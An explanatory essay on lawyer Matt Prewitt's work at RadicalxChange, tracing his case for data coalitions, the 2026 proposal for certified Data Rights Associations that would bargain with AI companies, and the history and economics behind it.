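# Matt Prewitt on data coalitions, shared ownership and the democratic governance of AI

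## Who Matt Prewitt is and where his ideas come from

Matt Prewitt is a lawyer and writer who works on the rules for who controls data, land and other assets that many people help make valuable. From 2019 to 2025 he helped lead the RadicalxChange Foundation, a nonprofit that designs new institutions for markets and democracy. Aspen Digital's *Matt Prewitt* credits him with helping pioneer the data coalition, an organization that bargains with companies over the use of data about its members. The members control the coalition, and it is legally bound to serve them.

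Prewitt bases the proposal on the claim that most data arises from the activity of groups, so neither a technology firm nor a single user has good grounds to decide alone what happens to it. Firms currently make that decision, which in his view gives them economic power and then political power. He thinks AI gives them more of both because it needs data in bulk.

### From antitrust law to RadicalxChange

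Prewitt earned an economics degree from Brown University in 2008 and a law degree from the University of Michigan in 2013. Sutter Health's *Matthew Prewitt*, a short biography from December 2023, adds that he clerked at the federal district court for the Southern District of New York and practised as an antitrust litigator. According to RadicalxChange's *Matt Prewitt*, he represented plaintiffs in antitrust cases and consumer class actions and has also advised the blockchain industry.

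The class actions work on a principle that also appears in his data proposals. Suppose a company overcharges a million customers by ten dollars each. Hardly anyone will sue over ten dollars, but a single suit on behalf of all of them is worth ten million, and the company has to take it seriously. A data coalition pools small stakes in much the same way. Prewitt tends to explain the idea through the history of trade unions, so the link to his old practice is only a plausible guess.

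Prewitt began researching the regulation of the data economy in 2018, according to MyData's *Matt Prewitt* (2023). That year, the economist and Microsoft researcher Glen Weyl and the law professor Eric Posner published *Radical Markets*, which proposed to reduce inequality and concentrated power by creating more markets with unfamiliar designs. Weyl founded RadicalxChange after the book came out, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups.

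The foundation held its first conference in Detroit in March 2019. About 400 scholars, artists, technologists, entrepreneurs and activists attended, and Weyl announced Prewitt and the artist Jennifer Morone as co-directors. RadicalxChange (2019) reported that volunteers had started more than 100 local meetup groups in the previous year. Many of the speakers came from the blockchain world, including Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who later sat on the foundation's board. But the discussion differed from that at other blockchain events. CoinDesk's *The RadicalxChange Movement's Crypto-Cypherpunk Appeal* found serious talk of social change where one would expect crypto theory.

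The foundation's best-known proposal for voting is quadratic voting. Each voter gets a budget of credits, and casting votes on an issue takes the square of their number in credits: one vote takes one credit, two take four, and ten take a hundred. Voters can show how much they care about an issue, but each extra vote takes more credits than the last. The foundation also proposes coalitions for data and partial common ownership for property. Under partial common ownership, a holder declares a price for an asset, pays a community a regular fee on that price, and must sell to anyone who offers it.

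In 2019 the foundation described its purpose as using "dramatically expanded competitive, free and open market mechanisms" to reduce inequality and heal political divides. A later self-description, which The Datasphere's *Radicalxchange* reproduces, puts plurality, equality, community and decentralization first and lists markets as one of five things to upgrade, along with democracy, the data economy, the commons and identity. By October 2025 the foundation was promising alternatives to "extractive, monopolistic, and polarizing systems" without mentioning markets. Mission statements are easy to rewrite, and these three don't prove much by themselves. But Prewitt helped run the foundation for most of that time, and his own work has a similar emphasis. According to his Aspen Digital biography, it is about democracy as a remedy for concentrated power.

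His present role is unclear because biographies call him both president and co-founder of RadicalxChange. *Welcoming Jess Scully* (2025), the foundation's newsletter of 30 September, introduced Scully, a former deputy lord mayor of Sydney, as the new executive director and listed Prewitt as president. Two weeks later the foundation's formal announcement, RadicalxChange (2025), called Prewitt "our former Executive Director" and Weyl the founder. Most likely, Prewitt had been both president and executive director, and gave up the second post.

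*Toward Associational Data Rights* (Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues, 2026), published in August 2026, gives the most recent description of Prewitt's role, listing him as co-founder of the RadicalxChange foundation. The ‌term is loose, since the foundation reserves "founder" for Weyl, but Prewitt was one of its first directors and joined within about a year of its start. He no longer runs RadicalxChange day to day but still identifies himself with it. Whether he remains president is unclear.

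### Plurality, and data as labour

Two bodies of thought fed into Prewitt's proposals, and Weyl had a hand in both.

Plurality is what Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, call their programme for technology that helps different social groups cooperate and share power. They set it out in *Plurality: The Future of Collaborative Technology and Democracy*, a book they developed in the open with many contributors. The programme is partly a reply to two other visions of the digital future, one in which experts and powerful AI systems run society from the centre, and another in which technology frees individuals from obligations to anyone. Weyl and Tang object that both leave out the congregations, neighbourhoods, professions and online communities in which people live, and they want tools that let such groups work together while remaining distinct. Tang joined the RadicalxChange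 board with Weyl and Buterin, in Tang's words "to explore the political dimension of decentralism".

The second source is the idea of data as labour. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, argued in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that digital services depend on the contributions of ordinary people and ought to pay for them. A translation program, for instance, relies on sentences that human translators wrote, yet they get nothing when the program takes over their work. Lanier wanted systems that record who contributed what and send contributors small payments.

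Weyl, Lanier and three other economists and researchers turned this into an economic argument in the 2018 article *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, and *Radical Markets* gave it a chapter. They contrasted treating data as capital, a by-product of consumption that belongs to whichever firm collects it, with treating it as labour, useful work for which the people who generate the data have a claim to be paid. On the second view, the market has a few very large buyers and a huge number of sellers, most of whom don't know they are selling. One person who refuses to supply data changes nothing, because the firm has millions of others. Weyl and his colleagues therefore suggested that the sellers form a union, as industrial workers had.

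Prewitt keeps the idea of a union but ties it less closely to wages. The 2026 brief lists three interests people have in their data: privacy, control over its uses, and fair value. Payment addresses only the third. One practical reason for the change is that a wage goes to the person who did the work, while data can concern several people. A DNA sample that one person sends to a testing company also reveals facts about parents, siblings and children, and paying the sender does nothing for them. Someone has to decide on behalf of the group whether to share such data at all, and setting a price doesn't settle that question.

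Prewitt and Weyl differ in emphasis and in the people they work with, but no open dispute between them is on record. Weyl seems to have moved in the same direction as Prewitt, from a book with markets in its title to one with collaboration and democracy. CoinDesk's *The Changemaker* (2020), a profile of Weyl, had already described his network as not exactly left or right. Prewitt has taken that further than most. He wrote the 2026 brief with Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, Lacey Strahm of the privacy-technology organisation OpenMined, and the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen. The brief, which readers could agree with without knowing about quadratic voting, draws on Alexis de Tocqueville's account of American civic associations and on the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which holds that decisions belong with the smallest community able to make them.

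### The podcast and the McCourt interviews

Prewitt hosts *RadicalxChange(s)*, the foundation's interview podcast, where his guests have included technologists and scholars of democracy and media. In two long interviews from 2024, he often proposes a theory of his own and asks the guest whether it holds. The interviews are therefore a useful record of his views, and he is sometimes franker in them than in his essays.

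The guest in both was Frank McCourt, an investor from a family that has built roads and other infrastructure since 1893. He founded Project Liberty, a $500 million effort to rebuild social media so that users own and control their personal data. Its main technical product is a protocol, a shared set of rules that would let people carry their social connections from one application to another.

In the first part of RadicalxChange's *Frank McCourt*, which My Podcast Data's *RadicalxChange(s)* dates to 28 May 2024, Prewitt and McCourt compared the internet with the American interstate highways. McCourt thought the two were clearly different because a road does not collect information about the people who drive on it. Prewitt was less sure. He pointed out that highways also remade people's lives, and that a town bypassed by an interstate could die within a decade without anyone compensating its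 residents. Some large businesses gained far more from the roads than the average driver did. Prewitt cares most about whether a few companies capture a network, and public or private funding does not decide that. Despite the damage they did, the highways stayed under management that served the public. He thought the internet stopped being managed that way sometime between 2008 and 2012, as smartphone apps took over, and that a handful of firms have taken most of its value since. He conceded that data collection reaches further into people's lives than roads ever did, perhaps far enough to make it different in kind.

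He then turned to what could be done, and here he came closest to stating the premise of all his work on data. Early in the twentieth century, he said, many people were stuck in degrading and exploitative jobs. Regulation helped somewhat, and so did workers organising and bargaining together. He wanted to find the equivalent for data. Individual rights would still be necessary, because without them people would have nothing to organise around.

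Prewitt also identified the weak point in the comparison. Factory workers knew who was in their group. They shared an employer and a building, and their interests mostly aligned. People whose data ends up in the same system belong to many overlapping groups and may not know about each other. Before they can bargain, somebody has to define the group. This is a serious difficulty, and more basic than the usual worry that people won't bother to join, because even keen members would need to know which association represents them on which data.

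McCourt said the comparison made a lot of sense, but then returned to the individual, saying he wants an internet where applications accept each user's terms instead of the other way round. The two positions sound alike but would have different results. If every user sets separate terms, a large platform can reject any one user and lose almost nothing, which is the problem unions were meant to solve.

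The second part of RadicalxChange's *Frank McCourt*, from July 2024, dealt with AI. Prewitt opened by asking whether AI would continue the troubles of social media, worsen them, or change their nature. McCourt answered that it would worsen them. He argued that large language models need enormous amounts of data and computing power, that about five companies have both, and that those companies got their data under the arrangements that were already causing harm. He wanted the design repaired before the technology grew more powerful.

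Prewitt's own contribution was more hesitant. He sorts worries about AI into monopoly, safety and geopolitics, which for him means the fear that China will build a very powerful system before the United States does. Addressing one of these worries can make another worse. Releasing AI models openly, so that anyone can run and modify them, looks like a good way to weaken a monopoly, but it might also give dangerous capabilities to careless people or a rival government.

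He wasn't convinced that openness would even deal with monopoly. He recalled that twenty years earlier, open data had seemed a strong force against concentrated power. Then AI companies found that they could train models on it. Anyone could use the data, but only a few firms had the expertise and computing power to exploit it at scale, so it helped them pull far ahead. Prewitt presented this as a historical irony, without figures, and did not claim to know whether open models would go the same way. Still, it explains a good deal about his later proposals. If free access favours whoever has the most computing power, opening up the data is not enough, and the people it came from need some say over the terms of its use.

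He had made a similar point earlier in the conversation with a story about the Khmer empire, which built Angkor Wat. He had read that the empire's excellent roads made it rich, but that when it weakened, its enemies marched their troops in along them. He suggested judging AI the same way, by what it does to a society in bad times as well as good.

Prewitt's main texts, with two that RadicalxChange issued during his time there, are these:

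- **2020:** the Data Freedom Act, RadicalxChange's draft framework for a law that would create and regulate data coalitions. It is a proposal and has never been a statute.
- **23 February 2021:** an essay on data coalitions in the magazine *Noema*. Noema's *Matt Prewitt* gives the dates of this and the next piece.
- **2 August 2022:** a second *Noema* essay, on making urban land a community asset.
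- **2023:** RadicalxChange's report on escrow agents, intermediaries that govern what information reaches whom.
- **August 2026:** *Toward Associational Data Rights*, the brief with Cochrane, Strahm and Viljoen, which recasts the data coalition as a Data Rights Association.

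## Why he thinks control of data concentrates power, and AI makes it worse

Prewitt made most of this argument in 2021, before chatbots came into wide use. *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* is written as if from 2022 and looks back on a law that had forced large companies to bargain with data coalitions. No legislature passed such a law, but the argument doesn't depend on that forecast, and his later work on AI builds on the same reasoning.

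### Why data needs governing

Prewitt begins with the traces people leave as they move around and use services, sometimes called "data exhaust". People had some legal rights over personal information, such as medical histories, and over intellectual property, such as copyrights, but hardly any over these traces. Prewitt wanted coalitions to negotiate even over data such as a pharmacy foot-traffic monitor's record that an unidentified person walked past on a Saturday afternoon.

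Prewitt argues that data describes many people at once, as a DNA sample does. A company values one person's record mainly because it helps predict what similar or connected people will do. The company can make such predictions only by combining many records. Disclosing information therefore affects people who had no part in the decision. For example, avoiding Gmail gives a person little privacy if most of their correspondents use it. Withholding information can also do harm, as when someone refuses to take part in contact tracing during an epidemic.

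From this he concludes that data "cannot be owned, but must be governed". Deciding what to do with it should be more like voting than spending one's own money.

That conclusion goes further than the premises. Many private decisions affect other people, from painting a house to repeating a friend's secret, and most societies leave them to individuals within a few rules. Shared effects justify some limit on individual choice, but that limit could be a tax or a ban instead of democratic governance. To justify democratic governance, Prewitt must also show that whoever holds the data gains power over everyone else. He later told Hopkinson (2024), in *Conversation with Matt Prewitt*, that "power begets power", so a small advantage now becomes a larger one later. He thinks this happens very easily with data, because the more one party knows about another, the more it can control them.

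### The printing press

Prewitt's main evidence is historical. As he tells it, the printing press let writers reach more readers but gave them less control. A writer could rent a press and print a few copies, but if the text sold well, larger publishers reprinted it and kept the profit. States responded with censorship after 1648. In 1710, the British Parliament passed the first copyright act, which gave authors a defence. Prewitt concludes that a new information technology shifts power to the owners of the machines until the law adapts.

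Prewitt is partly right, but his claim that printing "inexorably" concentrated power is too strong. Gutenberg did lose his equipment to his financier, Johann Fust, in 1455. But ownership of presses then spread. By 1500 printers had set up in more than 200 European towns, and many of them went bankrupt. In England the tightest concentration came from the law. In 1557 the Crown gave the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, a near-monopoly on printing, partly to help with censorship.

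The 1710 act is an awkward model as well. London booksellers lobbied for it after their old privileges lapsed, and authors commonly sold them the new rights for a lump sum. Prewitt also gets the term wrong. New books were protected for 14 years, renewable once if the author was still alive; the 21 years he mentions applied to books already in print. Weaker parties have good reason to bargain together if they would otherwise soon sell their rights to stronger ones. The real history may therefore support his case for data coalitions better than his own version, in which copyright is one of modern law's great successes.

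### How consent can go wrong

The harm Prewitt describes can arise even when everybody consents. Suppose Ana and Ben each value their privacy at $10, and either one's data reveals 80% of what there is to know about the other. If Ana expects Ben to sell his data, she expects to lose $8 worth of privacy whatever she does. Only $2 worth is left to protect, so she accepts $2 from a firm for her own data. Ben reasons the same way, and the firm pays a total of $4 for privacy the two of them valued at $20.

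This outcome depends on what Ana and Ben each expect the other to do. If Ana were sure that Ben would refuse, she would hold out for $10. But the firm can pay Ana $10 first. Ben then has only $2 worth of privacy left, so the firm gets both records for $12. If they are worth $15 to the firm, it makes a profit from a sale that destroys more value than it creates. If Ana and Ben had agreed to sell only together, they would have refused anything below $20, and there would have been no sale.

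Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi and colleagues showed in *Too Much Data* (2022) that these spillovers push down the price of data and lead people to share too much of it. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. Under some conditions, shutting down the data market would leave people better off.

This supports Prewitt's claim that individual consent can fail, though it is a theoretical result. The size of the loss depends on how much people value privacy and how much one person's data reveals about another. The result also supports remedies other than coalitions. Acemoglu and his colleagues proposed a mediator that would remove what each person's data reveals about others before the platform received it, which would not require members or votes.

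The same economists published a model of manipulation in 2025, in which a platform uses AI to learn which products look better than they are. Users lose if the false appeal lasts, because the platform can keep steering them towards bad products. If it wears off quickly, they benefit from the platform's use of AI, so in this model more data in a company's hands is not always bad for its users.

### Viljoen's relational theory

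Salomé Viljoen, Prewitt's co-author on the 2026 brief, had reached a similar view of data in a different way. Her law review article *Democratic Data*, in draft by April 2021, distinguishes vertical relations, between a person and the company that collects their data, from horizontal ones, between that person and everyone who shares the relevant features. Privacy law mostly deals with vertical relations. But the largest companies collect data chiefly to learn about populations, and they can apply what they learn to people who never gave them any data. In an example from the brief, a single mother in the Bronx buys a certain brand of orange juice, and a company learns something about other women in similar circumstances.

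Viljoen sees this as the purpose of collecting the data, whereas an economist would call it a spillover, a side effect of the sale. She also has a different objection, that data collection can deepen inequality, for instance when a technology that makes life convenient for the rich is used to discipline the poor. Neither paying people for their data nor improving consent forms would change that. She wants those with a stake in how data is used to have a say in the purposes it serves.

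Her theory fits Prewitt's conclusion but also shows a difficulty in it. A coalition represents only the people who join it, but horizontal relations also connect them to strangers outside it. If Ana and Ben belonged to different coalitions, the coalitions could undercut each other just as Ana and Ben did. The problem goes away only if the coalitions coordinate or one of them represents nearly everyone affected.

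### Co-production and infocapture

Viljoen and Prewitt combined their arguments in the 2026 brief. Its four authors state in an endnote that they do not necessarily all endorse every claim, so the brief is a less reliable guide to Prewitt's views than his essay.

Cochrane and colleagues call data "co-produced" when several parties take part in making it. A chatbot conversation depends on the person who typed the questions and on the writers and artists whose work was used to train the model, and it may be used to train the next model. Cochrane and colleagues extend this idea to AI agents that work with little supervision, since these still need human data to set goals and understand context. They even include a security system that watches people move around a building.

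The definition is too broad to show whose claim is strongest, since it treats nearly all data as co-produced. It also covers the company, which built the model and paid to run it. The brief seems to accept this, as it asks for shared governance and concedes that a fair division depends on the data and its use. Prewitt wrote in 2021 that such data "always" concerns and comes from many people, which the brief softens to "nearly always".

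Whichever company manages to collect the information then treats it as its own, which Cochrane and colleagues call "infocapture." Someone who films a birthday party with Meta's camera glasses also records the guests, and a company with facial recognition could then identify them. Cochrane and colleagues object to a company turning the video into commercial data on terms the guests had no part in setting, but not to friends sharing it.

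However, AI companies do not always claim ownership. Fortune's *Alex Karp was right* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agreement leaves customers the owners of their inputs and outputs, although it doesn't mention the intermediate reasoning a model produces before it answers. This complicates the brief's description of the law but supports Prewitt's older point, because a customer can formally own a conversation and still have little say over the system that processes it.

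Prewitt and his co-authors think control of data matters more with AI because the data can be used to replace or influence the people who supplied it. Gig platforms collect data on their workers and use it to manage them and automate some of their tasks. Chatbot conversations show a company how people respond to different kinds of persuasion. A religious community might also object to its members' data being used to build AI companions, even if no member used one.

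Their evidence of harm is weaker than their account of who has control. They cite a 2026 survey of young adults in which regular users of romantic AI companions were less likely to be in stable relationships. They treat the companions as the cause, but people in unhappy relationships may be more likely to seek out companions. A company could also build the same companion from data licensed on generous terms. Bargaining would change the product only if the communities supplying the data cared enough to refuse.

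### Ownership, openness or regulation

Individual ownership is the most obvious alternative to Prewitt's plan. Nobody would have to accept a majority's decision about their medical records, and people who care little about privacy could sell their data. AI strengthens the case for individual ownership, because a personal assistant builds up a detailed record of one user. Riley (2025), in *We Need to Control Personal AI Data*, considers control of that record more important than disputes over training data, open models or chips. If users could take an assistant's memory to a competitor, they would have some power over the company without joining a coalition.

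Prewitt compares individual ownership of data to thousands of people owning different threads in the same blanket. The brief gives the example of five people who each let Google see their location. The records show that all five attend the same church, which is known for its conservative preaching, so anyone with the data can guess their politics, though none of them disclosed it. The argument for collective control works well for location, genes and shopping. It is less convincing for a conversation with a chatbot about one's own depression, where a leak would mostly harm one person and a personal veto seems better than a vote. Prewitt would let dissatisfied members move to another coalition, which restores some individual choice.

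Supporters of open data point out that copying data doesn't use it up. If it is free, universities and small firms can work with it too, and everyone may gain. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained on a public archive that biologists had filled over decades. Closing off data could even strengthen the largest companies, since they can best afford licences and already hold private collections.

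Prewitt's answer, which he later also gave McCourt, is that open data most helps those with the most computing power. AlphaFold fits this claim, since Google DeepMind, not the biologists who supplied the archive, built it. But DeepMind released its predictions for some 200 million proteins for free, so open data led to an enormous public benefit as well as a lead for a rich company. In the interview with Hopkinson, Prewitt allowed that everybody may benefit from public information while the best-resourced actors pull further ahead. His objection is about relative power. Whether it outweighs the public benefit depends on the data involved, and he offers no general way to tell.

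Central regulation has the great advantage of protecting people who never organise. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, covers everyone in the bloc and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. A regulator can also ban a harmful use of data that a coalition might sell permission for. Cochrane and colleagues reply that no regulator can foresee every use of data, and that one set of rules can't suit communities with different values. One group may object to targeted ads that another gladly accepts in return for a free service.

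That is a fair account of what regulation misses, but it doesn't show that bargaining would do better, and the brief doesn't measure the "mixed success" it attributes to European law. The proposals combine regulation with bargaining. The brief supports minimum legal protections for privacy and children, and in 2021 Prewitt wanted people to be able to delegate their GDPR rights to a coalition.

### Data or computing power

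Prewitt's case against AI companies assumes that they need something from the people whose data they use. Radsch (2026) supports him in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, arguing that dominant firms gain their advantage by combining data across many products and markets. Some people at Anthropic once held a similar view. According to RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership*, a memo that circulated among the company's leaders in 2021 warned that large, centralised actors were training AI on many people's labour, keeping the profits, and in the long run making that labour obsolete. The memo became public through the lawsuit Bartz v. Anthropic.

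Others see data as one of several sources of power. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* also lists computing power, talent and routes to revenue. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that better AI requires ever more computing power, data and electricity, so the few parties that can afford them may capture all the value.

Prewitt's own reply on open data supports the same conclusion. If the richest companies win even when everyone has the same data, their advantage must come from machines, money or skill. His printing-press story is also about who owned the presses. This doesn't necessarily defeat his proposal, because factory workers had power without owning the factories, since the owners couldn't run them without labour. Data gives people similar power only if AI companies can't find a substitute for it.

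In some fields they can. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. It attempted problems in mathematics and coding, software checked its answers, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct ones. Nobody had to write out solutions for it to copy. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek also taught smaller models to reason using about 800,000 examples, most of them written by an AI model.

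But R1-Zero began as a model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, much of it written by people. Human data was still necessary, but DeepSeek already had it. That is a serious problem for anyone planning a data strike, which works by cutting off something the other side still needs.

Spending also suggests that computing power matters more than data, at least at current prices. Microsoft expected to invest about $80 billion in AI data centres in its 2025 fiscal year. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle the Bartz case, over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The comparison is rough, because these are different companies and the settlement was not a market price for training data. A low price may also reflect weak bargaining power rather than low value, as with Ana and Ben, who received $4 because they couldn't refuse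 together.

Mark Zuckerberg has said that most creators' individual work isn't valuable enough to matter for AI, a remark the Data Leverage Blog examined in 2024. Prewitt also thinks one person's data is worth little, but he and Zuckerberg differ over what a million people could demand.

People probably have the most leverage over data that companies need continually and can't generate themselves, such as fresh news or expert judgement in fields where software can't check the answer. Data about particular people is also hard to replace. For example, a company that wants to charge each family the most it will pay has to know something about that family. Prewitt's argument is therefore stronger on how companies predict and influence people than on how they build capable models.

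His recent work focuses more on data that companies don't already have. *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy* (Prewitt, 2025) argues that technological breakthroughs often reduce people's bargaining power for a time, and cites falling living standards during industrialisation. The economic historian Robert Allen found a milder effect in Britain. Real wages rose by about 12% between 1780 and 1840, but output per worker rose by 46%, so workers still got little of the gain for decades. *Three Pathways to Mitigating AI Power Concentration* again proposes collective bargaining as the answer.

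RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* develops this into a plan. Groups would produce new datasets of unusual quality and keep them closed, while supporting open AI models as far as safety allows. Open models would help these groups because, if many firms can run a good model, the model sells for less and whoever controls scarce data can bargain with all of the firms. The plan answers part of the objection about old data, but it leaves out most people, whose data is neither new nor unusual.

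It also assumes that AI companies will go on needing people. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) considers an unlikely but catastrophic case in which they don't. Owners of capital have always depended on workers, which has given workers some bargaining power, but human-level AI could end that dependence. If AI also continued to require huge investment and proprietary knowledge, a few companies could gain the power to go on strike against whole countries by cutting off their access. Prewitt expects the loss of bargaining power to be temporary, but in Carvalho's scenario people would no longer have anything the companies needed that they could withhold.

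## How data coalitions would bargain with AI companies

As long as companies need data from people, Prewitt wants a law that requires the companies to bargain for it. RadicalxChange sketched one in 2019 and published it in 2020 as the Data Freedom Act. No legislature took it up, so Prewitt looked for ways to start coalitions without a law. In 2026 he returned to legislation with a much more detailed plan.

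### From the Data Freedom Act to escrow agents

Under the Act, a company that wanted data about a coalition's members would have to get the coalition's permission. Prewitt argued in 2021 that this could not happen voluntarily, because companies would bypass the coalitions and buy from whoever charged the least. Regulators would also have to keep coalitions independent of the companies and help settle disputes between them. A coalition would have little to bargain with unless its members could delegate their rights under laws such as the GDPR.

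RadicalxChange has described the purpose of this bargaining both as income and as democratic control. Its summary of the proposal, *The Data Freedom Act*, treats data as digital labour and promises "a new source of income for ordinary people". But Erichsen and Prewitt (2020), in *Solving the Social Dilemma*, stressed democratic control. In Prewitt's 2021 essay, some coalitions seek revenue while others care about privacy or research. The 2026 brief also puts payment alongside privacy and control. The emphasis on pay seems to come more from how RadicalxChange presents the Act than from Prewitt's own early view of it.

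Prewitt's idea of how a coalition would apply pressure changed more clearly. In the 2021 essay, if a coalition couldn't agree terms with the messaging service Slack, its members couldn't use Slack. He expected the threat of such "strikes" to win better terms and give competitors an opening. But a strike also hurts the strikers, because someone whose employer runs on Slack can't go without it for long.

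Henderson and Prewitt (2023) conceded in *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents* that coalitions had "struggled to gain momentum" without government support. They asked what a coalition could do on its own, starting with how to stop members from leaking its data. One answer was a digital signature that convinces only one recipient. The coalition sends a member, Alice, a proof of the statement "either this record is true or I am Alice". Alice knows she didn't make the proof, so the record must be true. If she forwards it to Bob, he can't tell whether she made it herself. This works only when Bob has no other way to check the record. It would also do little to deter AI companies from using leaked data, since they have trained on huge amounts of text that nobody vouched for.

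Other tools let a company use data without receiving a copy. In federated learning, the company sends its model to the data. Differential privacy adds random noise to the answers, which makes it harder to work out any one person's record. But somebody still has to judge whether a particular use is acceptable. Henderson and Prewitt gave that job to an escrow agent, a neutral person or program with access to the information each side wants to hide from the other.

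In Henderson and Prewitt's example, Charlie wants to know where to go on Saturday night in Chicago. The best answer, a place called Sweet Tooth, comes from a coalition that wants its data to promote healthy eating. Charlie doesn't want anyone to learn about his love of sugar. If either side saw everything before deciding, the private information would already be revealed, so an escrow agent reviews the question and the answer and decides whether to release anything. The agent keeps a tamper-proof log for auditors. Hospitals have a more serious version of the problem when they want to pool mammograms to train a cancer detector without exposing patients. The drawback is that everyone must trust the escrow agent. Henderson and Prewitt accepted that such agents could become powerful, and relied on audits and appeals to restrain them.

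*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposed that journalists, researchers and creative workers, who already had organisations, bargain jointly with AI companies. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero unless producers can withhold it. In the United States, however, independent producers who agree on a price risk breaking antitrust law. Vincent and colleagues wanted regulators to declare joint bargaining lawful, though they admitted in a footnote that it could produce an unhealthy "labor cartel".

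Two pilots follow this approach. RadicalxChange helped write the rules for a dataset of British choir recordings, and is working with OpenMined on a tool that would let news organisations control who trains AI on their material. Both pilots can work without a new law, but they don't oblige AI companies to negotiate.

### The procedure proposed in 2026

The August 2026 brief would create that obligation. Cochrane and colleagues would open their Data Rights Associations to individuals, households, churches, small businesses and other small groups. In the 2021 essay, each person had a "designated" coalition. Henderson and Prewitt allowed people to join several, and the brief adds a rule that a member would generally have only one set of negotiated terms for each product, so that the deals don't contradict each other. A member could use one association for Google Search and another for Google's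 app store.

A regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission would have to certify an association before it could force a company to negotiate. Cochrane and colleagues suggest several ways to qualify. An association could show that the company holds data on 25,000 of its members, or that its members bring the company an estimated $1,000,000 in revenue a year. Facebook earned more than $200 per user in the United States and Canada in 2023, so 5,000 members there would be enough to meet the revenue threshold. That is fewer than one in 50,000 of its about 272 million monthly users in the two countries. Certification would also carry over to similar services, so an association certified to bargain over ChatGPT could approach Anthropic about Claude.

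This threshold is much lower than the one for American unions, which normally need majority support in a workplace. Associations would be easy to start, but Facebook's North American users could in theory form more than 50,000 qualifying ones. The company or a majority of the associations could therefore ask for joint bargaining. The regulator would decide how many groups the company had to deal with. If the associations failed to form those groups, the regulator would put everyone into one joint unit.

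Suppose such a unit has 30 associations, ten each in the small, medium and large classes. A simple majority, 16, can ratify an offer. But two-thirds of any class can block it, so seven of the ten small associations can stop a deal that the other 23 support. If each small association has 5,000 members, each medium one 50,000 and each large one a million, those seven represent about 0.3% of the members. The rule protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also gives very small ones a veto. After a veto, the talks would continue and the unit could approve several sets of terms, up to the number of bargaining groups the regulator had originally allowed.

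Once talks began, the company would have a duty to bargain in good faith. It would have to meet at reasonable times, hand over relevant information and keep existing terms unless the association agreed to change them. American labour law has similar rules, but they don't prevent delay. Bloomberg Law calculated in 2022 that new unions took 465 days on average to reach a first contract.

Cochrane and colleagues therefore add final-offer arbitration, in which each side submits its last proposal and a neutral panel picks one. Suppose the panel thinks $10 a member is fair. If the company offers $4 and the association asks for $30, the company wins because its figure is closer to $10. If the association had asked for $14, it would have won. This gives both sides a reason to make moderate proposals, whereas a panel that could choose a figure in between would encourage them to exaggerate.

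This method of arbitration works less well for questions of principle. If a religious association refuses to let its members' conversations train AI companions and the company insists on using them, neither side may have a moderate offer to make, and the panel would have to decide whose values prevail. Still, arbitration spares members the kind of strike Prewitt imagined in 2021. The brief also proposes barring companies from degrading a service or charging extra to punish people for joining an association, so members could keep using Slack during a dispute.

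Some of the negotiated terms would also apply to people who never joined. If an association won a ban on selling data to brokers, the company would have to apply it to all similar users by default, though anyone who preferred the company's own terms could opt out. Payments to a group of artists would go only to members. Default terms protect people who don't have time to read contracts, but they also let a small association change the terms for millions of non-members. The right to opt out limits that power only a little, since most people never change a default.

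Associations could demand independent audits to check compliance. Cochrane and colleagues imagine a company running its AI training on machines that produce cryptographic proof of which software and data they used. Auditors could then confirm, without reading members' conversations, that the training data didn't include them. Apple already uses such proofs to show what software its AI servers run. But a proof about one set of machines doesn't rule out a copy of the data on another, so auditors would still need some power to investigate the company.

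The associations' officers would owe members fiduciary duties of care, loyalty and disclosure. Members could sue them for a breach, and the regulator could revoke an association's licence.

### Participation and withdrawal

Facebook began letting users vote on changes to its rules, including its data policy, in 2009, but turnout never came close to the 30% of active users needed to make a result binding. About 666,000 people voted in April 2009, when Facebook had some 200 million users. In June 2012, about 343,000 of its 900 million users voted, or 0.04%. That December, about 669,000 people voted on a package that included ending the votes altogether. Roughly 88% of them opposed it, but Facebook had a billion users by then, so the result wasn't binding and the company went ahead.

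Cochrane and colleagues blame the design of the vote, because users knew far less than the company and could only accept or reject its proposals. That explains only part of the failure, since whether to keep the right to vote was a simple question. The 30% rule probably mattered more, because it made any one vote look pointless. An association would need far fewer people. With a threshold of 25,000 members, the turnout that was too low in December 2012 would be enough for 26 associations.

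Members also wouldn't have to master every policy. Garden (2024), who proposes similar "platform unions", expects these unions to build expertise about how platforms work, educate their members and monitor compliance. Most unions work this way, and it is a fair answer to the objection that ordinary users are too busy or ill-informed. But it leaves a few active people making decisions for everyone else.

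Companies might also leave rather than bargain. Cochrane and colleagues take their arbitration rule partly from the U.S. Senate's *Journalism Competition and Preservation Act of 2023*, a bill to let publishers negotiate jointly with large platforms. The bill never became law, but Australia and Canada passed news bargaining laws.

Australia's news bargaining law of February 2021 provided for final-offer arbitration. Facebook blocked news there for about a week, until the government agreed to amendments. Google and Facebook then signed deals with publishers that were reportedly worth more than A$200 million a year. The threat of arbitration was enough to secure these deals, and none took place because the government never designated a platform under the law. But in March 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it would not renew its deals.

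In Canada, Google agreed to pay news outlets C$100 million a year, while Meta judged that it could do without news and blocked it on Facebook and Instagram from August 2023. A year later, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that the country's news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on those two platforms.

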